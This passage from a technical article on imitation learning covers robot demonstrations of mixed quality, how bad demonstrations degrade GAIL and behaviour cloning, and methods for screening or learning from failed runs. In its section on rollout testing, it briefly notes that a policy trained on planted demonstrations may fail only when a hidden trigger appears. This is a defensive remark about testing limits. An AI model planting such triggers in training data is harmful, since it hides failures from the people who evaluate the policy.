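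where |S| is the number of states, H is the length of a run and N is the number of runs. The second term comes from having limited data and shrinks as N grows. The first does not contain N, so collecting more runs from the same mixture of people leaves it where it was.

Li and colleagues also prove that the first term disappears if the bad demonstrator enters none of the states the expert visits. The cloned policy then learns only correct actions in those states. However, the bad runs would have to start in different states from the expert's runs, because runs that start in the same state share at least that one.

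### A bridge and a ledge

Ten people steer a walking robot to a fork in a path. Eight take the bridge, for a return of +10, and two step off a ledge, for a return of −100. Everyone reaches the fork, so the mixture policy takes the bridge 80 per cent of the time and the ledge 20 per cent. Its average return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. A robot that stood still, for a return of 0, would do better, even though eight of the ten demonstrators did the task perfectly. The average is negative whenever more than one run in eleven goes off the ledge.

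The size of the penalty doesn't affect what the learner does. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000, the learner would still fall in a fifth of its runs, and its average return would be −192.

A learner might find a better policy by chance during training. Suppose that GAIL's policy currently takes the ledge only 5 per cent of the time, for an average return of +4.5. The best discriminator outputs 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2 for the ledge, which gives a cost of log 0.2, or −1.61. For the bridge it outputs 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54, and the cost is −0.61. The ledge has the lower cost, so training pushes the policy to take it more often.

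| How often the learner takes the ledge | Cost of the ledge | Cost of the bridge | Learner's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.04 | −0.59 | 8.9 |
| 5% | −1.61 | −0.61 | 4.5 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −12 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.85 | −34 |

The two costs are equal only at 20 per cent. Below that, training pushes the learner towards the ledge, and the push gets stronger as the learner gets better at avoiding the ledge. Above 20 per cent, training pushes the learner back towards the bridge, so GAIL improves a learner that is worse than its data.

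GAIL's optional bonus for randomness makes the result slightly worse. It pulls every choice towards an even split, so the learner would settle at more than 20 per cent. Ho and Ermon used the bonus in only one of their tasks.

### Five forks in a row

Now suppose the path has five forks, and a wrong turn at any of them makes the run worse but does not end it. The same two people go wrong at every fork and the other eight never do, so 20 per cent of the demonstrations contain an error.

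The mixture policy has no memory, so it goes wrong at each fork with probability 0.2, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, over five forks and 99 per cent over twenty.

This is consistent with the result about average returns. The demonstrators and the learner both average one error per run, so their average returns are equal if every error reduces the return by the same amount. But two of the ten demonstrators make all the errors, five each, while the learner spreads its errors over most of its runs. Someone who needs a flawless run gets one 80 per cent of the time from the demonstrators but only 33 per cent from the learner.

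The outcome depends on whether the policy can observe traces of earlier mistakes. Suppose each wrong turn leaves mud on the robot's legs, and the policy can see the mud. After the first fork, only good demonstrators have clean legs, so a learner with clean legs makes no further mistakes. The share of its runs with an error goes back to 20 per cent. With the same demonstrators, 80 per cent of the learner's runs are therefore flawless if it can see the mud, compared with 33 per cent if it cannot.

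### Short failures and long ones

When every step has equal weight, a failure that ends early counts for less than a success. In the first fork example, suppose crossing the bridge takes 50 steps and a fall ends the run after 10. The eight good runs contribute 400 steps and the two falls contribute 20, so failures make up 20 per cent of the runs but only 4.8 per cent of the steps.

Despite the lower weight of the short failures, a learner that can fit each state separately still falls 20 per cent of the time, because the data at the fork still contain eight turns towards the bridge and two towards the ledge. The weight matters when a learner has to compromise between states, as a small neural network does. Its fit then depends mostly on the long successful runs.

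With the same run lengths, a dataset in which 20 per cent of the *steps* are bad contains ten falls for every eight crossings. A learner that matched this ratio would fall in 56 per cent of its runs.

Failures can also be longer than successes. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) simulated a robot arm that has to carry a bowl to a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. The arm then continued without it until the 500-step limit, whereas the successful runs ended after about 325 steps. The failures were 80 per cent of the runs but about 86 per cent of the steps.

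### Learners that cannot act at random

When demonstrators disagree about what to do in a state, a mixture policy picks randomly among their actions. Many practical policies output only one action per state, so they must resolve the disagreement another way.

Suppose that a car can avoid an obstacle by steering at −1 (hard left) or +1 (hard right). Eight drivers in ten go left and two go right. A network trained to minimise squared error chooses the steering value u that minimises

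0.8 × (u + 1)² + 0.2 × (u − 1)²

The network outputs u = −0.6, a steering command that nobody demonstrated. If clearing the obstacle takes a turn of at least 0.8, the car hits it every time. If the demonstrations were split evenly between left and right, the network would steer straight ahead.

A policy can fail even when no demonstration is bad, for example when tea-makers disagree about when to add the milk. The derivation of the mixture policy assumes that the learner can represent any policy, but a network with one output per state cannot represent a mixture and may average distinct strategies instead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, treats this averaging as a source of error separate from fitting the data badly and from drifting into unfamiliar states. Bedi encountered it in the bowl task, where the network averaged the upward movement towards the bowl's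 vicinity with the downward movement towards the grasp, and produced no coherent behaviour unless it received the current phase of the task as an input.

Other learners output a probability for each action, and the user can have them always take the most likely one. In the fork example, the bridge has a probability of 80 per cent, so the robot always takes it and earns +10, and the bad demonstrations no longer lower its reward. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this for a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes answers at random. A model trained on that expert's output outperforms the expert if it concentrates enough of its probability on its most likely answers.

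Whether taking the most likely action filters out mistakes depends on how they are distributed. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, so that they don't pile up on the same wrong answer. Even a minority of bad demonstrations can be a problem if the good demonstrators disagree. Suppose 80 per cent of demonstrators cross safely, split evenly over five bridges, and the other 20 per cent walk off a ledge. Each bridge then has a probability of 16 per cent and the ledge has 20 per cent, so a robot that always takes the most likely action always falls.

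When most of the data at a state is bad, a policy that removes the randomness in the data does worse than one that reproduces it. A policy that exactly reproduced the mixture in Bedi's dataset would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The trained policy succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time, because it learned to open the gripper on almost every attempt. The same network trained on only the 16 clean runs succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time, so a shortage of good examples cannot explain the failure. Bedi chose 80 per cent contamination to make the effect easy to see, and considers 20 to 40 per cent more typical of real datasets.

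### How closely adversarial methods match the average

A rise and fall in performance during training is perhaps the most telling evidence for the mixture result. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, mainly propose a way to weight demonstrations, but they also ran standard methods for comparison. They trained one of these, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also recovers a reward function, to control a simulated four-legged robot. The only demonstrations came from partly trained policies, none of them optimal.

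AIRL's return first rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues explain that the demonstrations contained some very good individual steps, which helped the policy early on. As training continued, the method also took account of the worse steps, and its return settled at the average of all the demonstrations. The learner in the fork example behaves the same way when its fall rate starts at 5 per cent and training raises it to 20. Stopping early may therefore produce a better policy than training to the end, though someone without access to the true reward would struggle to know when to stop.

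Other results in the same paper show that imitation methods do not always match their demonstrations exactly. In a second test on the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues drew the data in equal parts from an optimal policy and four weaker ones. GAIL and AIRL both learned from this mixture without weighting. Both try to match the same occupancy measure, so they should earn the same return, but AIRL averaged 3,016 and GAIL 998. The optimal policy earned 4,787. At least one of the methods must have ended well away from the average of its demonstrators, so some of the poor performance must come from the training procedure rather than the data.

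Tangkaratt and colleagues varied the amount of contamination on four simulated walking and running robots. They took 10,000 state-action pairs from a good policy and added up to 7,500 from five weaker versions of it, for a bad share of up to 43 per cent. GAIL was among the best methods when the data were clean or about 9 per cent bad, and it got worse as the share rose. They attribute the decline to GAIL learning a mixture. The results are consistent with this, but bad data could also make a method worse without it learning a mixture, so the decline is weaker evidence than the rise and fall in AIRL. One variant of GAIL did very badly on two of the robots even with clean data.

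If a learner matches its demonstrations exactly, its return should rise linearly with the share of good demonstrations and reach the good demonstrator's level only when no bad ones remain. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, report a different result for Swimmer, a simulated three-link robot that moves forward by bending its joints. They used demonstrations from three sources: an optimal policy, a half-trained policy, and an optimal policy for a swimmer with a different joint locked. They varied the share of perfect demonstrations and split the rest equally between the other two sources.

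Plain GAIL did badly when few demonstrations were perfect. In Cao and Sadigh's main test, where only 1 per cent were perfect, it earned returns of about 20 and 12 on the two versions of the robot. Their method, which gives more weight to useful demonstrations, earned 122 and 167. Once the share of perfect demonstrations was high enough, plain GAIL also learned the optimal policy, and Cao and Sadigh conclude that the remaining demonstrations had no influence.

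If GAIL matched the demonstrations exactly, bad data could not have "no influence", because even 5 per cent of it should lower the return by 5 per cent of the gap between good and bad demonstrations. A loss that small could easily disappear in the variation between training runs. GAIL may also fail to reproduce rare behaviour faithfully, because it has few examples of it and fits them with a smooth function.

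The experiment also breaks one of the conditions of the proof. A swimmer with a different locked joint has different dynamics, so its occupancy measure satisfies a different version of the equation. The average of the three sources therefore may not correspond to any policy the target robot can carry out. The learner can only match that average as closely as its body allows, and some of the unsuitable behaviour may drop out because the robot cannot perform it. The Swimmer result is good evidence that GAIL can succeed in practice when a large enough majority of its data is good, but it does not cleanly test the formula.

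### Behaviour cloning on mixed data

In theory, behaviour cloning suffers when bad runs contain wrong actions in the states where the expert acts. Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, comparing cloning a single expert run with cloning that run plus a larger supplementary dataset. Adding the supplement made the results worse when it contained expert-style runs and copies of them with noise added to the actions. It improved the results when it contained the full training history of another learning agent, including its first attempts. One expert run covers few situations, so the extra coverage in the second case evidently outweighed the mistakes.

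Mixing demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators can also produce a worse policy than using either group's alone. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies to put a square nut on a rod in simulation, using runs from two experienced and two inexperienced operators. With 100 demonstrations and a generous time limit, policies succeeded 57 per cent of the time when trained on the experienced pair's runs, 52 per cent when trained on the inexperienced pair's, and 47 per cent when trained on an equal mix.

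The inexperienced operators were slower, so their half of the runs supplied 66 per cent of the training data. To test whether this imbalance caused the harm from mixing, Guo and colleagues retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often. They measured the harm as the number of extra demonstrations a mixed set needs, beyond what the separate value of each group implies. It was 14 per cent with equal drawing and 15 per cent without, so run length does not explain it. The simple steering problem does not fully explain it either, because their policies could represent several distinct actions for the same state.

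Guo and colleagues also found that, with 40 demonstrations, policies trained on only one of the two experienced operators did better than a policy trained on both. This suggests that part of the harm comes from combining people with different habits, and that removing the weaker operators would not eliminate it.

Including a large share of failed demonstrations sometimes makes no measurable difference. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) collected 50 successful and 50 failed human attempts to lift a cube with a simulated robot arm. A standard imitation method succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time when trained on the successes alone and 71.6 per cent when trained on all 100 attempts. If it had reproduced successes and failures in the proportions it was shown, it would have failed at least half the time.

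One likely reason is that the people were trying to lift the cube in every run. Much of a failed attempt, such as the reach towards the cube, can be correct, and people who miss a grasp do not all miss it in the same way. In Bedi's data, every failure contained the same wrong action in the same phase of the task. The two experiments also differ in task, learning method and share of failures, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. But the results fit the idea that scattered errors do less damage than consistent ones, which makes the number of failed runs a poor guide to the damage they will do.

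## How to find out whether a demonstration set contains bad demonstrations

Counting the failed runs is a natural place to start, because someone has usually noted how each run ended. The easiest checks use only the recordings, while those that take more effort need a trained policy and time on the robot.

### Outcome labels and human review

An *outcome label* records whether a run achieved its goal. A person can assign it during recording, or a program can check the final state, such as whether a cup is on the table. Labels are sometimes wrong. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) uses 930 robot runs from an earlier study that had labelled 1,340. A check of those 1,340 labels against the camera recordings led to 27 corrections, or 2 per cent. The runs came from trained policies, but people who label demonstrations can make the same mistakes.

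Even a correct label describes only how the run ended. *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to isolate one block by pushing the others away. A Gemini model acted as the expert and gave the robot short instructions. At one step it told the robot to move the blue cube, but the robot accidentally pushed the blue moon, which completed the task. A filter based on outcomes would keep this run, and a model trained to copy the instructions would learn to ask for the blue cube in that situation, even though that instruction did not cause the success.

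A run can also succeed without any accident and still be a bad example for the robot. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) removed some demonstrations from sets in which every one had succeeded, which raised the trained policy's success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points. In some demonstrations of one task, the robot picked up a marker pen by the edge of its cap, which the trained policy could not repeat reliably.

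Reviewers can catch some of what the labels miss by watching the recordings, especially if they note when a run went wrong as well as whether it did. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) annotates 29,500 robot runs this way, with the time and type of each failure and whether the robot recovered.

Reviewers agree fairly well on how a run failed. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people independently classified 30 failed runs without knowing how the system had been configured. Their majority verdict matched the original label in 27 cases, and most disagreements were between similar categories, such as a bad placement and a bad grasp. The reviewers already knew that all 30 runs had failed, and it is probably harder to spot an error, such as a missing tea bag, in a run that looks fine.

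Reviewers also need to be able to watch the demonstrations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) suspected from low returns that some human demonstrations in a public hammering dataset had failed. They could not easily check because the dataset contained only the policy's observations, not the full simulator state.

### Scores computed from the recordings

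Nobody can watch 100,000 runs closely, so researchers have proposed scores that rank demonstrations automatically. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks them by the frequencies in their movements, which tend to reveal novices' inefficient control. A score like this may pick out a demonstrator who hesitates while making tea, but not one who moves smoothly and serves a cup with no water in it.

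Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, take the state into account as well. Their method, DemInf, uses the *mutual information* between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions across the whole dataset, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The difference is large when demonstrators take many different actions overall but the same action in the same state. A demonstration's score is the average contribution of its steps to this difference.

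Suppose that eight of ten tea-making runs are correct and two leave out the water. In this simple case, a step contributes log₂ [P(a | s) / P(a)]. The runs have 28 steps in total, ten of which are "serve". When the cup holds only a tea bag, serving has a probability of 0.2, compared with 10/28 overall. Serving at that point therefore contributes log₂ 0.56, or −0.84 bits, while every other step contributes 1.49 bits. A correct run averages 1.49 bits per step, and a run without water averages 0.32.

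If eight of the ten people leave out the water, a correct run scores 1.14 and a dry one 0.98, so the gap nearly disappears. If all ten leave it out, every run gets the same score.

Real states and actions are continuous and often include images, so Hejna and colleagues compress them with neural networks and estimate each step's contribution from its nearest neighbours in the data. They score whole demonstrations rather than single steps because the exact moment to close the gripper is hard to predict even in good runs, so filtering out single steps might remove it.

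Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on a real robot arm with 60 demonstrations of putting a pen in a cup and 80 of loading a dish rack. In half of the runs, the operator deliberately made a mistake, such as dropping the object or taking a long way round. DemInf separated the good dish-rack runs from the bad ones as well as the true labels. On the pen task, a policy trained on the half that DemInf ranked higher did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on everything. They suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor data.

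DemInf's main weakness is that it can give high scores to useless but predictable behaviour, such as a robot's long pauses.

### Why held-out loss can miss contamination

The usual check in machine learning is to compute a trained policy's loss on data kept out of training. This detects a policy that has memorised its examples, but it cannot detect bad demonstrations if the held-out data comes from the same collection as the training data, because both contain roughly the same share of them.

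Suppose that two in ten held-out runs also serve a dry cup. In the state with only a tea bag in the cup, a policy that pours water 80 per cent of the time has an average loss of 0.50. One that pours 99 per cent of the time makes tea correctly more often, but its loss is 0.93. On held-out runs checked and found correct, the losses are 0.22 and 0.01, so the better policy scores better. A small validation set checked by hand is therefore more useful here than a large random one.

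In Cowling's experiment, the training and held-out recordings had the same defect, a pause before the operator's first movement. The task was to pick up a green ball with a small robot arm and drop it in a basket. Diffusion Policy, a learning method that generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96 per cent of its runs, the arm never left its rest position.

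Staying still was correct in the opening frames of the held-out recordings, so a policy that never moved did well on those frames. When Cowling trained on data without the pauses, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse. The two held-out sets contained different frames, so their errors are not strictly comparable. The test room was also darker than the recordings, which explains some of the policy's failures to start moving. But the held-out errors gave no indication that removing the pauses would help so much.

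Held-out loss can also mislead when the demonstrations are good. On one task in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, while the policy with the lowest held-out loss succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), the loss on a robot chess task with 100 demonstrations more than doubled after its lowest point, while success rose from zero to 10 per cent.

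One improvement is to measure the error only in the parts of a run that decide its outcome. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that error measured this way had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success across 27 policies, where −1 would be perfect. But if the held-out runs contain the wrong action at a critical moment, a policy that copies it will still get a low error.

### Running the policy and counting its failures

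The next check is to run the trained policy, preferably in the conditions where people will use it, and record how each run (called a *rollout*) fails. An average return can hide the kind of failure that matters most. In the bridge and ledge example, a robot that falls in 1 per cent of its runs has the same average return, 8.9, as one that never falls but wastes a little time.

Cowling's results show why a single success rate isn't enough either. With 200 demonstrations, the pretrained robot model SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of its rollouts, and another, π0.5, succeeded in 73 per cent. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71 and 73 per cent. SmolVLA often failed to start, but when it did move, it handled the ball about as well as π0.5.

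If many rollouts fail in the same way, the next step is to look for demonstrations that contain the same behaviour. For example, if a policy keeps dropping a bowl halfway to the plate, it makes sense to check when the gripper opens in the recordings. But failures also vary between training runs on identical data, so it is worth training more than one policy before blaming the demonstrations. Four versions of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

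Rare failures need many rollouts. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Rollouts without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
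| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Real-robot studies often use 10 to 30 rollouts per policy. At the ledge, the average return is negative if the robot falls in more than one in eleven runs (9.1 per cent). Thirty crossings without a fall are not quite enough to rule out a fall rate that high.

If a human reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen demonstrations from a large set and finds nothing wrong, 3 per cent of the set could still be bad.

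The calculation also assumes that the rollouts resemble later use. Cowling's Diffusion Policy models started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. A policy trained on planted demonstrations may fail only when a hidden trigger appears, and ordinary rollouts may never include that trigger.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Looking for the demonstrations behind a failure by eye is slow, and some researchers have automated it. Chen and colleagues call their method Demo-SCORE. It has four steps:

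1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several saved versions of it from different points in training, and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. Train a small classifier to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether the rollout will succeed.
4. Apply the classifier to every state in each demonstration, and discard the demonstrations with a low average.

The classifier can easily learn quirks of one version of the policy. Chen and colleagues therefore train several classifiers on rollouts from earlier versions and keep the one that performs best on rollouts from the last version. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, Demo-SCORE raised average success from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent with this cross-check and to 88.5 per cent without it. On four real tasks with a two-armed robot, the average gain was almost 30 percentage points.

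Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures to train on. Its classifier takes only the robot's own state as input, such as joint positions, so it could not distinguish pouring water from making the same movement with an empty kettle.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate each demonstration's effect on the policy more directly. They ask how the expected return would change if training gave a demonstration slightly more weight. Their estimate uses an *influence function*, a formula that approximates the effect of changing the training data without retraining the model. Leaving out a constant that depends on the length of a run, the score of a demonstration ξ is

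score(ξ) = average over rollouts τ of [ R(τ) × Σ I(rollout step, demonstration step) ]

R(τ) is +1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one. I is the change in the log-probability of the rollout's action when the demonstration step gets more weight. The sum covers every pair of a rollout step and a demonstration step. A demonstration gets a low score if it makes the actions in failed rollouts more likely or those in successful rollouts less likely.

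We can calculate the scores exactly for the eight correct tea-making runs and two dry ones. The cloned policy pours water 80 per cent of the time, so its expected return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A dry run scores −0.16 because giving it more weight makes dry cups more common, while a correct run scores +0.04. Based on these scores, we would expect removing one dry run to raise the return by 0.16. Retraining without it would raise the return by 0.18.

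Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm with only 25 rollouts per task. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, upwards or sideways depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but sideways pulls appeared more often with a white background. In front of a white background, the policy often wrongly pulled sideways and succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised this to 84 per cent. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute failures to the book on top, and DemInf rated the more predictable sideways pulls higher.

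In another task, the robot could slide a box under a shelf or pick it up and move it first. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time. Demo-SCORE could not run because it had no successes to learn from. CUPID's filtering and selection favoured demonstrations in which the robot picked the box up, and success rose to between 84 and 88 per cent.

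The sliding demonstrations were not bad when people recorded them. A low CUPID score therefore means that a demonstration hurts this policy in these tests, which is a reason to inspect it but not proof that the demonstrator made a mistake. The demonstrations people rate highest are also not always the most useful for training. In Agia and colleagues' simulated tests, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the highest human ratings, but policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did at least as well. On one task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

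Scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much computation as training the policy, the scores are noisy when there are few rollouts, and the user must decide how many demonstrations to remove. Other methods learn a weight for each demonstration during training instead of removing whole demonstrations.

### Testing a screening method on known bad runs

A screening method may find nothing because the data is clean or because the method cannot detect the defect. One way to tell which is to add some known bad demonstrations to a set of checked good ones, run the method without giving it the labels, and count how many bad demonstrations it catches and how many good ones it discards. The final step is to train a policy on the remaining demonstrations.

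Bedi did this in a simple simulation of moving an object to a target, making 40 per cent of the demonstrations defective. In one set, the defects were subtle, such as tremor, detours and runs cut short. In the other, the defect was that the gripper opened early and dropped the object. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random clean run above a random defective one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

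| Screening method | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, early release | Policy success after screening for early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Distance to similar runs, using states and actions | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No screening | – | – | 36.0% |
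| Perfect screening | – | – | 62.7% |

Outlier detection worked very well on subtle defects but was close to useless on early release. The smoothness score tended to rank runs that dropped the object above clean ones. Even the best method recovered less than half of the success lost to early release. Bedi used only three training runs per method, so small differences in the last column mean little. Bedi chose these two kinds of defect partly because one is visible in the actions and the other only in the states.

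Testing on known bad runs can also make a screening method look better than it is. In the bowl task, failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, and five scoring methods separated the two groups perfectly. When Bedi cut every run to the same length, the detection scores of these methods fell to between 0.44 and 0.76, because they had mostly been measuring length. The policy results from that experiment are harder to use because Bedi kept 60 of the 80 runs when only 16 were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 bad runs in the training set.

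The number of added runs matters for the same reason as the number of rollouts. A method that catches all 20 known bad runs could still miss 14 per cent of similar ones.

### Artificial and human demonstrations

Errors generated by a program are easy to add to a dataset, but they may not resemble the errors people make. The best evidence for this concern is indirect. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with adversarial imitation, varying over 50 design choices. Most of the demonstrations came from trained policies, but they also had human demonstrations for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

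The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were artificial or human. AIRL's training signal worked best with artificial demonstrations, and showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states usually helped. With human demonstrations, GAIL's signal worked better, the discriminator did better without the actions, and techniques that stop it from memorising details helped more.

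Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People pause to think, choose different actions in the same situation and decide for themselves when they have finished. In these tasks the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the human data exactly. GAIL's measure of mismatch has an upper limit, while AIRL's can grow without bound, which may make GAIL more tolerant of a mismatch. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, but acknowledge that two tasks are too few to generalize from.

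The study compared artificial and human demonstrations, but it didn't compare artificial and human errors. Still, if the source of ordinary demonstrations can change which method works best, the source of the errors may too. Robustness tests that use half-trained policies, added noise or reversed actions are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data from tired or confused people, though they can show that it fails on a particular defect.

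Mistakes that operators make on purpose are closer to genuine mistakes but still differ from them. In Hejna and colleagues' robot tests, the deliberately bad runs were much longer than the good ones, which made them easier for at least one rival method to find. A better source is the operators' own past mistakes, such as runs that reviewers have already rejected. These include runs where someone served a dry cup, believing the tea was fine.

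## When failures are labelled: learning what to avoid

Someone who knows which demonstrations failed can delete them and train on the rest. This works well if enough good runs remain, as they did in Bedi's bowl task. But a failed run contains information, such as where the hazards are and how far a person got before something went wrong. A method that uses this information should outperform the same method trained on the successes alone.

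### Searching near a failed attempt

Sometimes a robot has only a human teacher's failed attempts to learn from. Grollman and Billard studied this case in *Donut as I do* (2011) and gave a longer account in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), which describes three uses for such attempts. A failed attempt shows the robot what not to do. It is also a rough guide to success, because the teacher was trying to succeed. The spread between several attempts indicates how widely the robot should search.

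In one task, a robot moving a single joint had to make a foam block stand on end, learning from two failed human attempts. A standard method would fit a bell curve to the demonstrated speeds at each joint angle and use the average. That might work if one attempt was too slow and the other too fast, but not if both were too slow.

Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a "donut":

D(v) = 2 × N(v; μ, wide) − N(v; μ, narrow)

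Both terms are bell curves centred on the demonstrated average μ. At the strongest setting they cancel at the centre, so the average speed has a probability of zero and the most likely speeds lie on either side of it. These peaks lie three standard deviations of the demonstrations from the average when the wide curve's standard deviation is about 3.1 times the demonstrations' and the narrow curve's is about 1.6 times.

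The strength of this effect depends on how much the attempts differ. When they are nearly identical, the donut shrinks to something like an ordinary bell curve and the robot copies them, but when they differ, the robot tries something new. If its own attempt fails, it adds that attempt to the data and refits the curves.

The method therefore treats agreement between failed attempts as a sign that people were doing the right thing. This is sensible for the reach towards the block, which everyone probably gets right, but wrong when people share a misunderstanding. If two people both serve tea without water, their attempts agree on the mistake, and the robot will copy it.

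Grollman and Billard found that failed attempts contain information that can help a robot succeed, but concluded that a robot with more joints would probably need further help from the user. Each extra joint adds directions in which the robot can deviate. A follow-up by Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, had more encouraging results. A robot learning ping-pong from failed human attempts learned faster than one using a random strategy, especially in higher dimensions.

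### Rewarding distance from failures

People who have recorded failures usually have some successes too. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), use both. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, a relative of Ziebart and colleagues' method that finds the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the successful runs. They then add the failures:

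maximise H(π) + θ · z − (λ/2) ‖θ‖²
subject to μ(π) = μ_S and μ(π) − μ_F = z

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and μ_S and μ_F are the average feature totals of the successful and failed runs. z is the gap between the learner's average feature totals and those of the failed runs, and θ holds a weight for each feature. Maximising θ · z makes the gap large, while the last term keeps θ from growing without limit. The learner starts each comparison from the same situations as the runs it is compared with.

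The solution is a reward with two sets of weights, (w_S + w_F) · φ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy for the current reward and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Adjust w_S slightly, lowering the weight of any feature that the learner shows more often than the successes do and raising the weight of any that it shows less often.
3. Set w_F = (μ(π) − μ_F) / λ.
4. Reduce λ by a fixed factor, unless it has reached its minimum.

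Because λ starts large, w_F is tiny at first and the learner mostly imitates the successes. The failures gain influence as λ falls. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced this gradual change, called annealing, because step 3 goes directly to its solution while step 2 moves slowly, and this difference can make training oscillate.

A tea-making example with two features, "used a tea bag" and "added water", shows another benefit of annealing. Successful runs score 1 on both features, while failed runs score 1 for the bag and 0 for the water. Early in training, the learner might score 0.5 on both.

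| Stage | λ | Learner's score on each feature | w_F for tea bag | w_F for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with annealing | 10 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Early, without annealing | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Late | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.95 |

Without annealing, the failures would at first strongly discourage using a tea bag, just because the failed runs contained one. By the time λ has fallen to 1, the learner has learned from the successes to use a tea bag, and the failures discourage almost nothing except leaving out the water. Shiarlis and colleagues make the same argument about "partial" failures, which resemble the successes on some features and differ on others.

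The formula for w_F pushes the learner further in whichever direction it already differs from the failures. If failed drivers kept one metre from pedestrians and the learner keeps half a metre, the formula pushes it even closer. The formula helps only if the successful demonstrations have already taught the learner to keep more than one metre away.

The equations also limit what the failures can add. If both sets of runs start in the same situations and use the same features, matching the successes fixes z. The failures then don't affect the fully converged policy, though they may change how quickly training converges. They can have a lasting effect only if they start from situations that the successes don't cover.

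Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, on data from a real telepresence robot, and on a standard decision-making problem called Factory. As expected from the equations, the method converged faster than maximum causal entropy IRL and generalised better, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

### Subtracting one divergence from another

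Inverse reinforcement learning from failure needs hand-chosen features and a model of the environment in which to plan. ContraDICE, from Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, needs neither. It learns offline, from recordings alone, and compares whole occupancy measures:

minimise over ρ: KL(ρ ‖ ρ_G) − α × KL(ρ ‖ ρ_B)

The first term draws the learner's occupancy measure ρ towards that of the good demonstrations. The second pushes it away from that of the bad ones, with a strength set by α.

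Subtracting a divergence is risky. Each KL term on its own is convex, shaped like a bowl with no local dips in which training could get stuck, but the difference between two bowls can have any shape. Hoang and colleagues prove that this difference stays convex if α is at most 1. Writing out the logarithms shows why:

(1 − α) × Σ ρ log ρ − Σ ρ × (log ρ_G − α log ρ_B)

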